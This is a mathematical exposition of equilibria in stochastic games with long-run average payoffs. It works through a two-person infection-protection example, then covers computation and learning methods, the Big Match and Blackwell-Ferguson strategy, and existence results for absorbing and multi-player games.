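The states are "neither ill" (0), "only Ana ill" (A), "only Ben ill" (B) and "both ill" (AB). Let $a_0$ and $a_B$ be the rates at which Ana falls ill in states 0 and B, and let $b_0$ and $b_A$ be Ben's rates in states 0 and A. Without protection, $a_0 = b_0 = 0.1$ and $a_B = b_A = 2$. Protection in a state sets that rate to zero. In the long run the process must leave each state as often as it enters it, so the shares of time satisfy

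$$\begin{aligned}
(a_0 + b_0)\,\pi_0 &= \pi_A + \pi_B, \\
(1 + b_A)\,\pi_A &= a_0 \pi_0 + \pi_{AB}, \\
(1 + a_B)\,\pi_B &= b_0 \pi_0 + \pi_{AB}, \\
2\,\pi_{AB} &= b_A \pi_A + a_B \pi_B,
\end{aligned}$$

and add up to 1. Any one of the four balance equations follows from the other three, which makes it a useful check on the arithmetic. Ana's average cost is $\pi_A + \pi_{AB}$ plus 0.15 times the share of time she uses protection.

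Ill people recover whatever anyone does, so the process can always reach state 0. The game is therefore unichain and has a stationary equilibrium. Outside infection keeps the disease from disappearing for good. He, Luczak and Ross (2024) study this kind of model for large populations in *Cutoff for the logistic SIS epidemic model with self-infection* and note that outside infection gives it a long-run distribution in which people still fall ill.

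### Constant choices

Suppose first that each player must choose once and for all between always using protection when healthy and never using it. If neither uses it, the balance equations give

$$\pi_0 = \tfrac{10}{14}, \quad \pi_A = \pi_B = \tfrac{1}{14}, \quad \pi_{AB} = \tfrac{2}{14},$$

so each is ill 3/14 of the time, at a cost of 0.214.

*Decay towards the overall-healthy state in SIS epidemics on networks* (2013) gives general rates for $N$ people who all meet each other, and these confirm the result. With $j$ people ill, the number ill rises by one at rate $(\beta j + \varepsilon)(N-j)$ and falls by one at rate $j\delta$. With $N=2$, $\beta = 1.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 1$, it rises at rate 0.2 from zero and 2 from one, and falls at rate 1 from one and 2 from two. The shares of time with zero, one and two people ill are then 5/7, 1/7 and 1/7, as before.

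If only Ana uses protection, she pays 0.15 and never falls ill again. Ben can then catch the disease only from outside, so he is ill $0.1/1.1 = 1/11$ of the time. The costs, with Ana's first, are:

| | Ben never protects | Ben always protects |
|---|---|---|
| Ana never protects | 0.214, 0.214 | 0.091, 0.150 |
| Ana always protects | 0.150, 0.091 | 0.150, 0.150 |

There are two equilibria in which exactly one person uses protection. That person would raise their average loss from 0.150 to 0.214 by stopping, and the other would raise theirs from 0.091 to 0.150 by starting. Each person prefers the equilibrium in which the other uses protection.

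There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each player decides by a single random draw before play begins. If Ben protects with probability $p$, Ana is indifferent when

$$\frac{p}{11} + \frac{3(1-p)}{14} = 0.15, \qquad \text{so} \quad p = \frac{99}{190} \approx 0.521.$$

Each then expects to pay 0.15.

*Decentralized Protection Strategies against SIS Epidemics in Networks* (Trajanovski, Hayel and colleagues, 2014) studies the same kind of once-and-for-all choice for computer owners who can buy antivirus software. When all $N$ computers are connected to one another, the number that stay unprotected in a pure equilibrium is the smaller of $N$ and $1/((1-C/H)\tau)$ rounded up. Here $C$ is the cost of protection, $H > C$ is the cost of being infected all the time, and $\tau$, which must exceed $1/(N-1)$, is the infection rate per contact divided by the recovery rate. If $\tau = 0.5$ and $C/H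 = 0.15$, three computers stay unprotected however large the network is. As with Ana and Ben, the equilibrium condition doesn't determine which ones.

### Choices that depend on the state

Once players can respond to who is ill, all three of these equilibria fail. Suppose Ben never uses protection, and Ana uses it only while Ben is ill and she is healthy. Then $a_0 = b_0 = 0.1$, $a_B = 0$ and $b_A = 2$, which gives

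$$\pi_0 = 0.80, \quad \pi_A = 0.04, \quad \pi_B = 0.12, \quad \pi_{AB} = 0.04.$$

Ana is ill 8% of the time and uses protection 12% of the time, so her average loss is $0.08 + 0.15 \times 0.12 = 0.098$. This is less than the 0.150 she loses with constant protection, because most of her risk comes from the short periods when Ben is ill. The mixed equilibrium also fails, because protecting only while Ben is ill gives her an average loss of 0.098 if his draw was "never" and 0.091 if it was "always", both below 0.15.

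If Ben does the same, neither ever infects the other, and the two are never ill together in the long run. The shares are $\pi_0 = 5/6$ and $\pi_A = \pi_B = 1/12$, and each person pays

$$\frac{1}{12} + \frac{0.15}{12} = \frac{23}{240} \approx 0.096.$$

Ana has a choice in only two states, "neither ill" and "only Ben ill", so she has four deterministic stationary strategies. So does Ben. Ana's costs are:

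| Ana protects | Ben protects never | Ben protects only while Ana is ill | Ben protects always | Ben protects only while Ana is healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0.214 | 0.160 | 0.091 | 0.139 |
| only while Ben is ill | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.093 |
| always | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| only while Ben is healthy | 0.236 | 0.217 | 0.150 | 0.150 |

The second column shows that no deviation helps Ana when Ben protects only while she is ill. By symmetry, none helps Ben, so the pair is an equilibrium.

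If protection costs $c$, each player's average cost is $(1+c)/12$ in the equilibrium, compared with $c$ from always protecting and 0.160 from never protecting. The strategies therefore remain an equilibrium for any $c$ between 1/11 and 0.92. With $c = 0.15$, they also remain an equilibrium for any positive outside infection rate up to about 0.176. Above that rate, always protecting has a lower average cost.

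### Why four deviations are enough

Ben's strategy is stationary, so one of Ana's four deterministic stationary strategies is a best response to it. If none of the four beats her current strategy, no other strategy does.

The optimality equation gives a second proof. For costs in continuous time it is

$$g = \min_a \Big[\, c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} q(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(h(s') - h(s)\big) \Big],$$

where $c(s,a)$ is the cost per unit of time and $q$ gives the rates. With $h(0) = 0$, the equilibrium has $g \approx 0.096$, $h(A) \approx 0.904$, $h(B) \approx 0.054$ and $h(AB) \approx 0.931$. Ana's two choices can now be checked separately:

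- When neither is ill, protection costs 0.15 and saves only $0.1 \times 0.904 \approx 0.090$, so she should go without it.
- When only Ben is ill, protection costs 0.15 and saves $2 \times (0.931 - 0.054) \approx 1.754$, so she should use it.

In a game with ten such states, a player would have 1,024 deterministic strategies, but this test would need only ten comparisons.

A similar calculation shows that the equilibrium is the only stationary one. Whatever stationary strategy Ben uses, falling ill while he is healthy costs Ana at most 1.15 in total, because her illness lasts one unit of time on average and she can then protect herself until Ben recovers. Protecting herself while he is healthy therefore saves at most 0.115, less than its cost. Falling ill while Ben is ill costs her at least 0.85, so protection then saves at least 1.7, more than its cost. State 0 always recurs and neither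 player protects in it, so each is sometimes ill alone, and the other must then protect.

Players who use the history can't do much better or worse. No pair of strategies has a combined cost below $23/120 \approx 0.192$, which Ana and Ben already achieve. Ana can also guarantee herself a cost of at most 0.098 by protecting only while Ben is ill, and Ben can do the same. So in every Nash equilibrium, if the averages converge, each person's cost is between 0.094 and 0.098, a much narrower range than folk theorems usually allow.

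In *Disease dynamics in a stochastic network game*, Eksin et al. (2017) also let people respond to whether their contacts are currently ill. *Game-Theoretic Frameworks for Epidemic Spreading and Human Decision Making* (2021) calls their solution a "myopic" equilibrium, with fixed weights for how much a person wants to socialise, avoid infection and avoid infecting others. In the long-run average game, the weight on infection instead comes from the model, as differences in $h$.

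Eksin et al. find that concern for others among ill people does more to stop the disease than caution among healthy ones. In Ana and Ben's game, the selfish reason for not infecting the other person is weak. If Ben never protects himself, an ill Ana would give up at most about 0.025 of payoff per unit of time to avoid infecting him.

### A general checking procedure

The same steps work for any finite unichain game:

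1. List the states, the actions available in each, the costs and the transition rates. Check that the process can reach some particular state from everywhere, whatever the players do.
2. Find a candidate. Lozovanu and Pickl suggest starting from any profile and letting the players switch to best responses in turn. If they stop switching, the result is an equilibrium.
3. If they cycle, as in the board-game example, look for a candidate that randomises.
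4. Solve the balance equations and compute every player's average cost.
5. For each player, hold the others' strategies fixed and solve for $g$ and $h$ under the player's own strategy.
6. In every state, compare the action in use with each alternative, using $h$. If an alternative is better, switch to it and go back to step 4. If none is better for any player, the candidate is an equilibrium.
7. Recompute the costs of a few deviations from the balance equations. They should all be at least as high as the equilibrium cost.

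In step 3, each player's probabilities have to make the *other* player indifferent. In Singh and Hemachandra's two-state game, for example, player 1's two actions in state 1 earn $6-2q$ and $4+q$ if player 2 stays there with probability $q$. These are equal at player 2's equilibrium probability, $q = 2/3$.

Some mistakes are easy to make:

- Keeping the old shares of time after a deviation. In the equilibrium, Ana spends 0.0125 on protection, so it may seem that she could cut her cost to 0.083 by stopping. But she would then be ill more often and pay 0.160.
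- Treating the two people's infections as independent. Trajanovski and colleagues use an approximation of this kind, which is meant for networks. If we add outside infection to their equation and apply it to two unprotected people, each is ill 52% of the time, compared with the correct 21%.
- Confusing one draw before play with constant switching. If Ana and Ben each switched protection on and off very quickly, so that it was on 52.1% of the time whether or not they were ill, each would pay 0.160. In the mixed equilibrium with a single draw, each pays 0.150.
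- Using rates as probabilities. A rate of 2 can't be a probability, but dividing every rate by 4 gives valid probabilities for periods of a quarter of a time unit. The process stays where it is with the remaining probability, and the long-run shares don't change.
- Recomputing the average cost after changing only one state at a time. Suppose protection costs 0.13 and both people use it only while both are healthy. Nobody falls ill in the long run, and each pays 0.13. If Ana stops protecting in that state, her cost rises to 0.139. If she starts protecting while Ben is ill, nothing changes, because he never is. If she does both, her cost falls to 0.093. The test in step 6 finds this improvement, because $h$ also covers states that the current profile never revisits.
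- Rejecting a candidate because of what a player does in a transient state. Filar, Schultz and colleagues (1991), in *Nonlinear programming and stationary equilibria in stochastic games*, give an example in which one player chooses between 1 and 0 in the first period and earns 0 forever after. Tossing a coin is optimal for the long-run average, but it fails a test that Sobel had proposed. Passing step 6 in every state proves that a candidate is an equilibrium, but failing it in a transient state doesn't prove the opposite.

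### Larger games as optimisation problems

For larger games, a computer can search for a profile that passes the test. Let $d^i(s,a)$ be the shortfall of action $a$ for player $i$, meaning how much worse it is than the optimality equation allows. For a unichain game, one can solve

$$\min_{\sigma,\,g,\,h} \; \sum_{i,s,a} \sigma^i(a \mid s)\, d^i(s,a) \quad \text{subject to } d^i(s,a) \ge 0 \text{ for all } i, s, a.$$

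The objective is never negative, and a value of zero proves that $\sigma$ is an equilibrium. No player can gain more than the value of the objective by deviating, but this bound can be loose. If neither Ana nor Ben uses protection, each has a shortfall of 1.628 in the state where only the other is ill, so the objective is about 3.26. But each of these two states occurs only 1/14 of the time, so the best deviation gains $1.628/14 \approx 0.116$.

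Filar and colleagues give an optimization program that covers all finite games, including those with several recurrent classes. Its variables include each player's average payoff from every starting state and two sets of bias terms. One set limits what any deviation can earn, and the other ensures that the stated payoffs are the ones the profile produces. A profile is a stationary equilibrium exactly when some choice of these variables makes the objective zero.

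Filar and colleagues warn that a small positive objective in their program doesn't prove that a profile is nearly an equilibrium. Suppose a patient earns 1 a day once cured and 0 otherwise. One drug cures her at once, and another cures her with probability 0.001 a day and does permanent harm with the same probability. If she always takes the second drug, the objective can be as low as 0.001, but she would gain 0.5 a day by switching. In discounted games, an objective of $\gamma$ limits the gain from deviating to $\gamma/(1-\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the discount factor. This bound becomes useless as $\beta$ approaches 1.

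*A mathematical programming based characterization of Nash equilibria* (2012) extends the approach to some games with constraints, such as a limit on a player's average spending.

These programs aren't convex, so a standard solver may stop at a local minimum above zero. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) also proves that finding even an approximate stationary equilibrium is PPAD-hard in discounted games in which only one player at a time has a choice. This means it is at least as hard as finding an equilibrium of an arbitrary two-player game played once. Long-run average games are at least that hard too, because a repeated game is a stochastic game with one state.

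In the special case where only one of two players influences the state, *Computing stationary Nash equilibria of undiscounted single-controller stochastic games* (2002) reduces finding an equilibrium to a linear complementarity problem, which combines linear inequalities with the condition that one variable in each of several pairs be zero. Lemke's algorithm, a standard method that moves from corner to corner much like the simplex method, can then find an equilibrium.

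One can also solve a discounted game with very patient players, much as in the existence proof by Federgruen and colleagues. Roch and Wang (2025) justify this approach in *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* for irreducible games where the transition probabilities are uncertain and each player prepares for the worst case within a given set. They show that when the discount factor is close enough to 1, every ε-equilibrium of the discounted game is also an approximate equilibrium for the long-run average, with an error proportional to ε.

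### Learning an equilibrium from play

Players can also approach an equilibrium by adjusting their strategies as they go. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Dynamic Information Flow Tracking Games* (2020) does this for a computer network's defender and an attacker. Its algorithm estimates how the sum of shortfalls would respond to a change in strategy, and changes the strategies in the direction that lowers the sum. The strategies change more slowly than the estimates, so the estimates have time to adjust. The paper proves that the strategies to which the algorithm converges are an equilibrium.

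Roch and Wang use a similar method for their uncertain games but prove less. Their algorithm converges to a point where small changes no longer reduce a smoothed version of the sum, but that point may not be an equilibrium. They also propose a method that converges to an equilibrium, but it needs extra assumptions and must repeatedly solve an ordinary matrix game.

The policy gradient method in *A Payoff-Based Policy Gradient Method in Stochastic Games with Long-Run Average Payoffs* needs less information. Players see the state, their own actions and their own payoffs, and don't need to know the transition probabilities. They repeat four steps:

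1. Each player shifts their current strategy by a small amount $\delta$ in a random direction $z$.
2. Everyone keeps the shifted strategies for $T$ periods, so that the effect of the starting state fades.
3. Each player observes their next payoff and multiplies it by $z$ and by $d/\delta$, where $d$ is the number of probabilities the player can vary. On average, the result is close to the gradient, which shows how the player's long-run payoff responds to small changes in strategy.
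4. Each player adds the estimate, multiplied by a step size $\gamma$, to a running score for each action in each state. Actions with higher scores then get higher probabilities.

The method assumes that every stationary profile leads to a single long-run distribution over states and that the effect of the starting state shrinks by at least a fixed factor each period. It also assumes that the ratio of a state's long-run probabilities under any two profiles is bounded. Under these assumptions, a profile is an equilibrium exactly when no player can gain, to first order, from a small change in their own strategy.

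Ana and Ben's game violates the assumptions, because perfect protection can reduce the share of time spent in a state to zero. The gradient for an action is its advantage times that share, so it's zero in a state that never recurs. When protection costs 0.13, learning can therefore get stuck at the profile in which both protect only while both are healthy. No small change to Ana's strategy lowers her cost to first order, but changing her action in two states would cut it from 0.13 to 0.093. If protection let through 1% of infections, the gradient would no longer be zero, but learning would be slow because the state in which only Ben is ill would occur just 0.1% of the time.

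Even when the assumptions hold, convergence requires a stability condition. Let $v(\sigma)$ collect all the players' gradients. An equilibrium $\sigma^*$ is globally neutrally stable if

$$\langle v(\sigma), \sigma - \sigma^* \rangle \le 0 \quad \text{for every stationary profile } \sigma,$$

which means that the gradients never point away from $\sigma^*$ overall. It is globally variationally stable if equality holds only when $\sigma$ is an equilibrium. If every equilibrium is neutrally stable and at least one is variationally stable, play converges to an equilibrium with probability 1, for suitable choices of $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $T$. With protection at 0.15 and a very small leak, Ana and Ben's game meets these conditions. In every state where Ana has a choice, a small shift towards protecting only while Ben is ill lowers her cost, whatever stationary strategies the two are using.

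The paper suggests $\gamma = 1/t$, $\delta = t^{-1/3}$ and $T = \sqrt{t}$ for update number $t$. With these values, 10,000 updates take about 670,000 periods, or more than 1,800 years if a period is a day. The method is therefore better suited to simulations than to describing how a household learns. The theorem does not establish how close play will be to equilibrium after a given number of updates. It is also an open question whether the method works for zero-sum games in general.

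Learning is easier to organise when the game repeatedly ends and restarts. *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* (2022) studies games that stop at random, in which players update their strategies between episodes. A game with long-run average payoffs never restarts, so players have to wait for the effect of the current state to fade before they can judge a new strategy.

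## When the game can become stuck in a state

In Ana and Ben's game, infection from outside the house keeps restarting the disease. Without outside infection, "neither ill" is an absorbing state, because once both are healthy nobody can catch anything. Lasting immunity, chronic illness and death also create absorbing states. When play can end up in different absorbing states, a game may have no stationary equilibrium, and it's much harder to prove that any equilibrium exists.

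### Extinction, immunity and death

Keep the rates from the two-person game but set outside infection to zero. Let $T_1$ and $T_2$ be the expected times until the disease disappears when one person or both are ill and neither uses protection. Then

$$T_2 = \tfrac12 + T_1, \qquad T_1 = \tfrac{1}{2.9} + \tfrac{1.9}{2.9}\,T_2,$$

which gives $T_1 = 1.95$ and $T_2 = 2.45$. If an illness lasts five days on average, an outbreak that starts with both people ill is over after about 12 days. Protection can only shorten it. The long-run share of time spent ill is therefore zero under every profile.

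Never using protection then has a long-run average cost of zero. No strategy can have a lower one, so it is an equilibrium for both people never to use protection. It is also an equilibrium for each person to use protection only while the other is ill, because the long-run average cost is again zero. The two equilibria therefore can't be distinguished by their long-run average costs.

The total cost until the disease disappears does distinguish them. Suppose only Ana is ill. If Ben protects himself until she recovers, his expected total cost is 0.15. If neither ever uses protection, he can expect to be ill for about 1.28 units of time, at a cost of 1.28. When the disease eventually disappears however the players act, total cost is usually the better payoff to model.

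If people can become immune or chronically ill, even a two-week outbreak can affect the long-run average, because it can determine who ends up in which state.

If a person's daily risk of death stays above some fixed positive level under every strategy, the person is certain to die eventually, and every strategy has the same long-run average payoff, which is the payoff the modeller assigned to being dead. The modeller can avoid this by replacing each person who dies with a newcomer, which removes the absorbing state, or by using a discounted or total payoff.

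Absorbing states can also make the average payoff jump, as in the example of the treatment with no best intensity. Suppose a healthy person earns 1 a day and a chronically ill person earns 0. If the daily risk of chronic illness rises from zero to one in a million, a healthy person's long-run average drops from 1 to 0, although over 50 years the same risk lowers the expected average by less than 1%. Because of such jumps, the existence proof for irreducible games fails here.

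### The Big Match

The best-known example is the Big Match, a two-player zero-sum game with one state that isn't absorbing. Each day Ben picks 0 or 1, and Ana guesses his choice before she sees it. As long as she guesses 0, she earns 1 on days when she is right and 0 on days when she is wrong. The first time she guesses 1, the result of that day repeats forever. Ana wants a high average and Ben wants her to have a low one. Her payoffs are:

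| | Ben picks 0 | Ben picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana guesses 0 | 1 today | 0 today |
| Ana guesses 1 | 0 forever | 1 forever |

Guessing 1 is an irreversible step, like moving out of the house.

Ben can hold Ana's expected payoff at 1/2 by tossing a fair coin every day, whether she keeps guessing 0 or ends the game.

What Ana can guarantee is much less clear. Suppose she uses a stationary strategy, guessing 1 with probability $p$ each day. If $p > 0$, Ben always picks 0, and she eventually guesses 1 and is wrong. If $p = 0$, Ben always picks 1, and she is wrong every day. In both cases her long-run average payoff is 0.

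The game has no stationary equilibrium either. If Ana sometimes guesses 1, Ben's best response is to pick 0 every time, and then she should never guess 1. But if she never guesses 1, Ben should pick 1 every time, and then she should guess 1 immediately.

Ana still can't guarantee more than 0 if her probabilities depend on the date but not on Ben's past choices. If she is certain to guess 1 eventually when Ben always picks 0, he can always pick 0, and she ends up with 0. Otherwise, there is a date after which she is very unlikely to guess 1 for the first time. Ben can then pick 0 until that date and 1 from then on. If Ana guesses 1 before the date, the game ends and she gets 0 forever. If she doesn't, she is almost certain to be wrong every day after it.

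### Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy

Blackwell and Ferguson showed in 1968 that Ana can guarantee an average payoff as close to 1/2 as she likes. She chooses a whole number $N$ and starts a score $s$ at $N+1$. The score rises by 1 whenever Ben picks 0 and falls by 1 whenever he picks 1. Each day she guesses 1 with probability $1/s^2$.

With $N = 9$, the score starts at 10, so she guesses 1 with probability 1/100 on the first day. If Ben has picked 0 five more times than 1, her score is 15 and the probability is 1/225. If he has picked 1 five more times than 0, the score is 5 and the probability is 1/25. At a score of 1, she is certain to guess 1.

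A high score means that guessing 0 has worked well, so Ana takes less risk of ending the game on the wrong day. A low score means that Ben has often picked 1, making her guesses of 0 wrong, so she becomes more likely to guess 1. Ben then can't keep picking 1 without giving her a permanent win.

The choice of $1/s^2$ makes the two effects balance exactly. Give each score the worth

$$\varphi(s) = \frac{s-1}{2s}.$$

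If Ben picks 0, Ana ends the game with 0 forever with probability $1/s^2$, and otherwise her score rises to $s+1$. If he picks 1, she wins forever with probability $1/s^2$, and otherwise the score falls to $s-1$. For every $s \ge 2$,

$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{s^2}\Big)\varphi(s+1) = \varphi(s), \qquad \frac{1}{s^2} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{s^2}\Big)\varphi(s-1) = \varphi(s).$$

The expected worth therefore stays the same whatever Ben picks. At $s = 1$ the worth is 0, so Ana can't lose any worth by ending the game there.

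If play never ends, the score stays at 1 or above, so Ben's 1s never outnumber his 0s by more than $N$. Ana's long-run average is then at least 1/2, which is more than the worth of any score. Her expected long-run average is therefore at least the worth of the starting score, $N/(2(N+1))$. This bound is 0.45 for $N = 9$ and 0.495 for $N = 99$.

The same strategy works when the game stops after $n$ days, even if Ana doesn't know $n$. Counting the payoffs before she guesses 1 as well, her expected average is at least

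$$\frac{N}{2(N+1)} - \frac{N}{2n},$$

or about 0.446 for $N = 9$ and $n = 1{,}000$.

No strategy guarantees Ana exactly 1/2. If she never guesses 1, she earns 0 when Ben always picks 1. If she guesses 1 with positive probability after some sequence of Ben's choices, Ben can repeat that sequence, pick 0 on the day she might guess 1, and toss a coin every day afterwards. Her expected average is then below 1/2. The value of the game is 1/2, but only Ben has an optimal strategy.

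Neyman points out that history can matter when a single strategy has to perform well under many different time preferences, so the common advice to ignore sunk costs and consider only what lies ahead does not always apply. In the Big Match, Ana has to respond to yesterday's payoff even though it has no effect on the state.

### Every two-player zero-sum game has a value

Discounting makes the Big Match much easier. At a discount rate $\lambda$, Ana has an optimal stationary strategy, which is to guess 1 with probability $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. It guarantees her 1/2 at every rate, which is also the value of the game with long-run average payoffs. But as $\lambda$ tends to zero, the strategy approaches never guessing 1, which guarantees her nothing.

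Mertens and Neyman proved in 1981 that in every two-player zero-sum stochastic game with finitely many states and actions, the discounted values from each starting state converge to a number $v$ as the discount rate $\lambda$ tends to zero. For every $\varepsilon > 0$, the maximizing player has a strategy that guarantees at least $v - \varepsilon$, and the minimizing player has one that holds the payoff to at most $v + \varepsilon$. The same strategies give these guarantees in all sufficiently long finite games, in all discounted games with sufficiently small $\lambda$, and in the infinite game. Kohlberg had proved this in 1974 for absorbing games, which have only one state that isn't absorbing.

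Their strategy generalizes Ana's use of a score. Each day the player uses an optimal strategy for a discounted game, but adjusts the discount rate as play goes on. The player becomes more patient after payoffs above the value and less patient after payoffs below it. In the Big Match, guessing 1 with probability $1/s^2$ is optimal for Ana if her discount rate is $1/(s^2-1)$.

Changing the discount rate this often could lose a little value each time. Bewley and Kohlberg had shown that in a finite game, the discounted value near $\lambda = 0$ is a convergent series in fractional powers of $\lambda$, so it can't keep rising and falling as $\lambda$ tends to zero. Mertens and Neyman used this result to show that the changes in value add up to a small total.

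The theorem also makes threats possible in games that aren't zero-sum. In a two-player game, one player can hold the other's payoff down to nearly its minmax value by playing as if their only goal were to minimize it. Neyman later proved that long-run minmax values also exist in games with more players.

### Why the limit of discounted equilibria can mislead

For general payoffs, one can find an equilibrium of a unichain game by solving discounted games and letting the discount rate tend to zero, but Sorin showed in 1986 that this method can fail in an absorbing game, even with only two players.

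His example changes one number in the Big Match. Ana's payoffs are the same as before. Ben now has payoffs of his own, which are 1 on each day that Ana wrongly guesses 0, and 2 a day forever if she wrongly guesses 1. In each cell, Ana's payoff comes first:

| | Ben picks 0 | Ben picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana guesses 0 | 1, 0 today | 0, 1 today |
| Ana guesses 1 | 0, 2 forever | 1, 0 forever |

In the stationary equilibrium of the game with discount rate $\lambda$, Ben tosses a fair coin and Ana guesses 1 with probability $\lambda/(2+\lambda)$. Ana's payoff is 1/2 and Ben's is 2/3 at every discount rate. Sorin proved that no other equilibrium payoffs are possible in the discounted game, even if the players base their moves on the history of play.

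As $\lambda$ tends to zero, so does Ana's probability of guessing 1. In the limit she always guesses 0 while Ben tosses a coin, and each earns an average of 1/2. These strategies aren't an equilibrium for the long-run average, because Ben could earn 1 by always picking 1.

The pair of payoffs (1/2, 2/3) isn't an equilibrium payoff for the long-run average either, even with other strategies:

- Ana can guarantee nearly 1/2 with Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy. Ben can guarantee 2/3 by picking 0 with probability 1/3 every day. In equilibrium they must get at least these amounts, including after any history that their strategies can produce.
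- As long as Ana guesses 0, the two payoffs add up to 1 each day. This is less than $1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6$, so an equilibrium can't let the players go on like this forever. Ana must eventually guess 1 with probability 1.
- Whichever way the game then ends, twice Ana's payoff plus Ben's equals 2. For payoffs of 1/2 and 2/3 this sum is only 5/3.

Equilibrium payoffs for the long-run average do exist. Suppose Ben picks 0 with some probability $q$ between 1/3 and 1/2, and Ana guesses 1 with a very small probability each day. The game eventually ends, with expected payoffs of $1-q$ for Ana and $2q$ for Ben. If Ana never guessed 1, she would earn $q$, which is no more than $1-q$. Ben would like to pick 0 more often to raise his chance of getting 2 forever. But if Ana guesses 1 with probability 1/10,000 a day, she usually has thousands of days to check how often he picks 0. If the share clearly differs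 from $q$, she switches to a strategy that limits his payoff to about 2/3.

These strategies produce every pair of payoffs on the line segment from (1/2, 1) to (2/3, 2/3), and no other pair is possible. The discounted equilibrium payoff stays a fixed distance away from that segment at every discount rate. The profiles with small $p$ are uniform ε-equilibria, so they are also ε-equilibria of the discounted game when players are very patient. Two profiles can therefore both be nearly stable for patient players and give Ben very different payoffs. A modeller who computes only the exact discounted equilibrium will find 2/3 for Ben and miss the equilibria in which he gets up to 1.

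### Two players: an ε-equilibrium always exists

Vrieze and Thuijsman proved in 1989 that every two-player absorbing game has a uniform equilibrium payoff. They start with discounted equilibria, but repair the limit instead of using it as it is. Let $x_\lambda$ be a stationary equilibrium at discount rate $\lambda$, let $p$ be the chance per period that it ends the game, and let $r$ and $r^*$ be the expected payoffs per period before and after the end. Solan writes the discounted payoff as

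$$g_\lambda = \alpha_\lambda\, r + (1-\alpha_\lambda)\, r^*, \qquad \alpha_\lambda = \frac{\lambda(1-p)}{p + \lambda(1-p)}.$$

In Sorin's example $\alpha_\lambda$ is 2/3 at every discount rate. The discounted payoff is therefore 2/3 of (1/2, 1/2), the payoff before the game ends, plus 1/3 of (1/2, 1), the payoff after it ends, which gives (1/2, 2/3). As the discount rate falls, the expected wait for the end grows as fast as the player's patience, so the days before the end keep their weight. In a long-run average, those days have no weight once the game ends.

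Vrieze and Thuijsman therefore separate the two parts. If the limit of the strategies $x_\lambda$ ends the game, the players can use that limit, with threats. If it doesn't, and both players earn enough by staying in the game forever, they stay, again with threats. Otherwise they end the game by using other actions very rarely, as Ana does in Sorin's example, and get the payoff $r^*$ or a similar one.

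Vieille extended the theorem to all finite two-player stochastic games in 2000, in a pair of papers. With several states that aren't absorbing, players may move around inside a group of states for a long time before they leave it. The proof has two stages:

1. Vieille looks for groups of states in which the players can remain forever with payoffs that both accept, using threats where necessary. The proof treats each of these groups as a single absorbing state. This reduces the problem to recursive games, in which players earn nothing until they reach an absorbing state.
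2. To solve the recursive games, Vieille restricts the players' strategies so that certain actions always keep some small probability. This prevents the sudden changes in recurrent classes that make payoffs jump, so a fixed-point argument applies. The minimum probabilities then tend to zero. The players follow the resulting pattern of common and rare actions, test each other's frequencies, and punish whoever fails a test.

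If Ana and Ben are the only players, any finite infection model has an ε-equilibrium for every $\varepsilon > 0$, whatever combination of extinction, immunity, chronic illness and death it contains. The players' strategies may need to depend on the history of play. An exact equilibrium may not exist, as in the Big Match.

### Three players who take turns

A third player can make even these strategies inadequate. Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze published an example in 1997, and Solan works through it in his survey. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo share a house. Each day, each of them decides whether to stay or to move out. As long as all three stay, they earn 0. The first day on which anyone moves out settles everyone's daily payoff forever:

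| Who moves out first | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana alone | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Ben alone | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Cleo alone | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Ana and Ben | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben and Cleo | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ana and Cleo | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The game stays the same if we replace Ana with Ben, Ben with Cleo, and Cleo with Ana. Ben most wants Ana to move out, Cleo most wants Ben to, and Ana most wants Cleo to.

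There is no stationary equilibrium. Consider who moves out with positive probability:

- **Nobody.** Everyone earns 0, and each of them could earn 1 by leaving alone.
- **Only Ana.** Cleo earns 0, but would earn 1 by leaving, either alone or on the same day as Ana.
- **Ana and Ben.** Ana earns 1 by leaving, whether or not Ben leaves too, and 0 by waiting for him to go. She should leave at once. But then Ben earns 3 by staying and 0 by leaving, so he shouldn't leave.
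- **All three.** If we compare Ana's payoff from leaving with her payoff from waiting, she is willing to leave only if Ben is more likely to leave on a given day than Cleo is. By rotation, Ben is willing only if Cleo is more likely to leave than Ana, and Cleo only if Ana is more likely to leave than Ben. All three can't be true.

Rotating the names covers the other cases. The game has no stationary ε-equilibrium for small ε either.

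It does have an equilibrium in which the players take turns. On the first day Ana tosses a coin to decide whether to leave, and the others stay. On the second day Ben does the same, on the third day Cleo does, and then it is Ana's turn again. The expected payoffs $g$ at the start satisfy

$$g = \tfrac12(1,3,0) + \tfrac14(0,1,3) + \tfrac18(3,0,1) + \tfrac18\, g,$$

so $g = (1,2,1)$. If Ana stays on the first day, Ben is next, and by rotation the payoffs from then on are (1, 1, 2).

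Nobody can gain by deviating on the first day. Ana gets 1 whether she leaves or stays, and so does Cleo. Ben gets 2 on average by staying, because Ana might leave and give him 3. If he leaves, he gets 0 when Ana leaves too and 1 when she doesn't, an average of 1/2. The other days work the same way.

A longer series of deviations doesn't help either, because the two remaining players toss their coins whatever the third one does, and the game soon ends. The strategies depend only on the date, so the players need neither threats nor statistical tests. But the probabilities repeat in a cycle and never converge to a stationary profile.

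### More players and quitting games

Solan proved in 1999 that every three-player absorbing game has a uniform equilibrium payoff. His main idea is to cap each player's payoff per period before absorption at that player's minmax value, and then take the limit of discounted equilibria of this modified game.

Suppose the limiting strategies don't end the game. As before, the limiting payoff is a mixture of the payoff before the end and the payoff after it. The equilibrium gives each player at least the minmax value, and the payoff before the end is now at most that value. So if the payoff after the end has any weight, it is at least as high as the mixture for every player. Solan uses this to show that the players can end the game on acceptable terms, by taking turns as in the example or by using other exits. If the payoff before the end has all the weight, the players can stay in the game forever,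 with threats against anyone who deviates.

The same method covers absorbing games with any number of players if the players form two teams and teammates have the same payoffs. It doesn't extend to four-player games in general. Solan and Vieille constructed a four-player game in which no ε-equilibrium stays close to a single stationary profile while the players test one another. A four-player game may also lack a simple rotation like the one in the three-person house.

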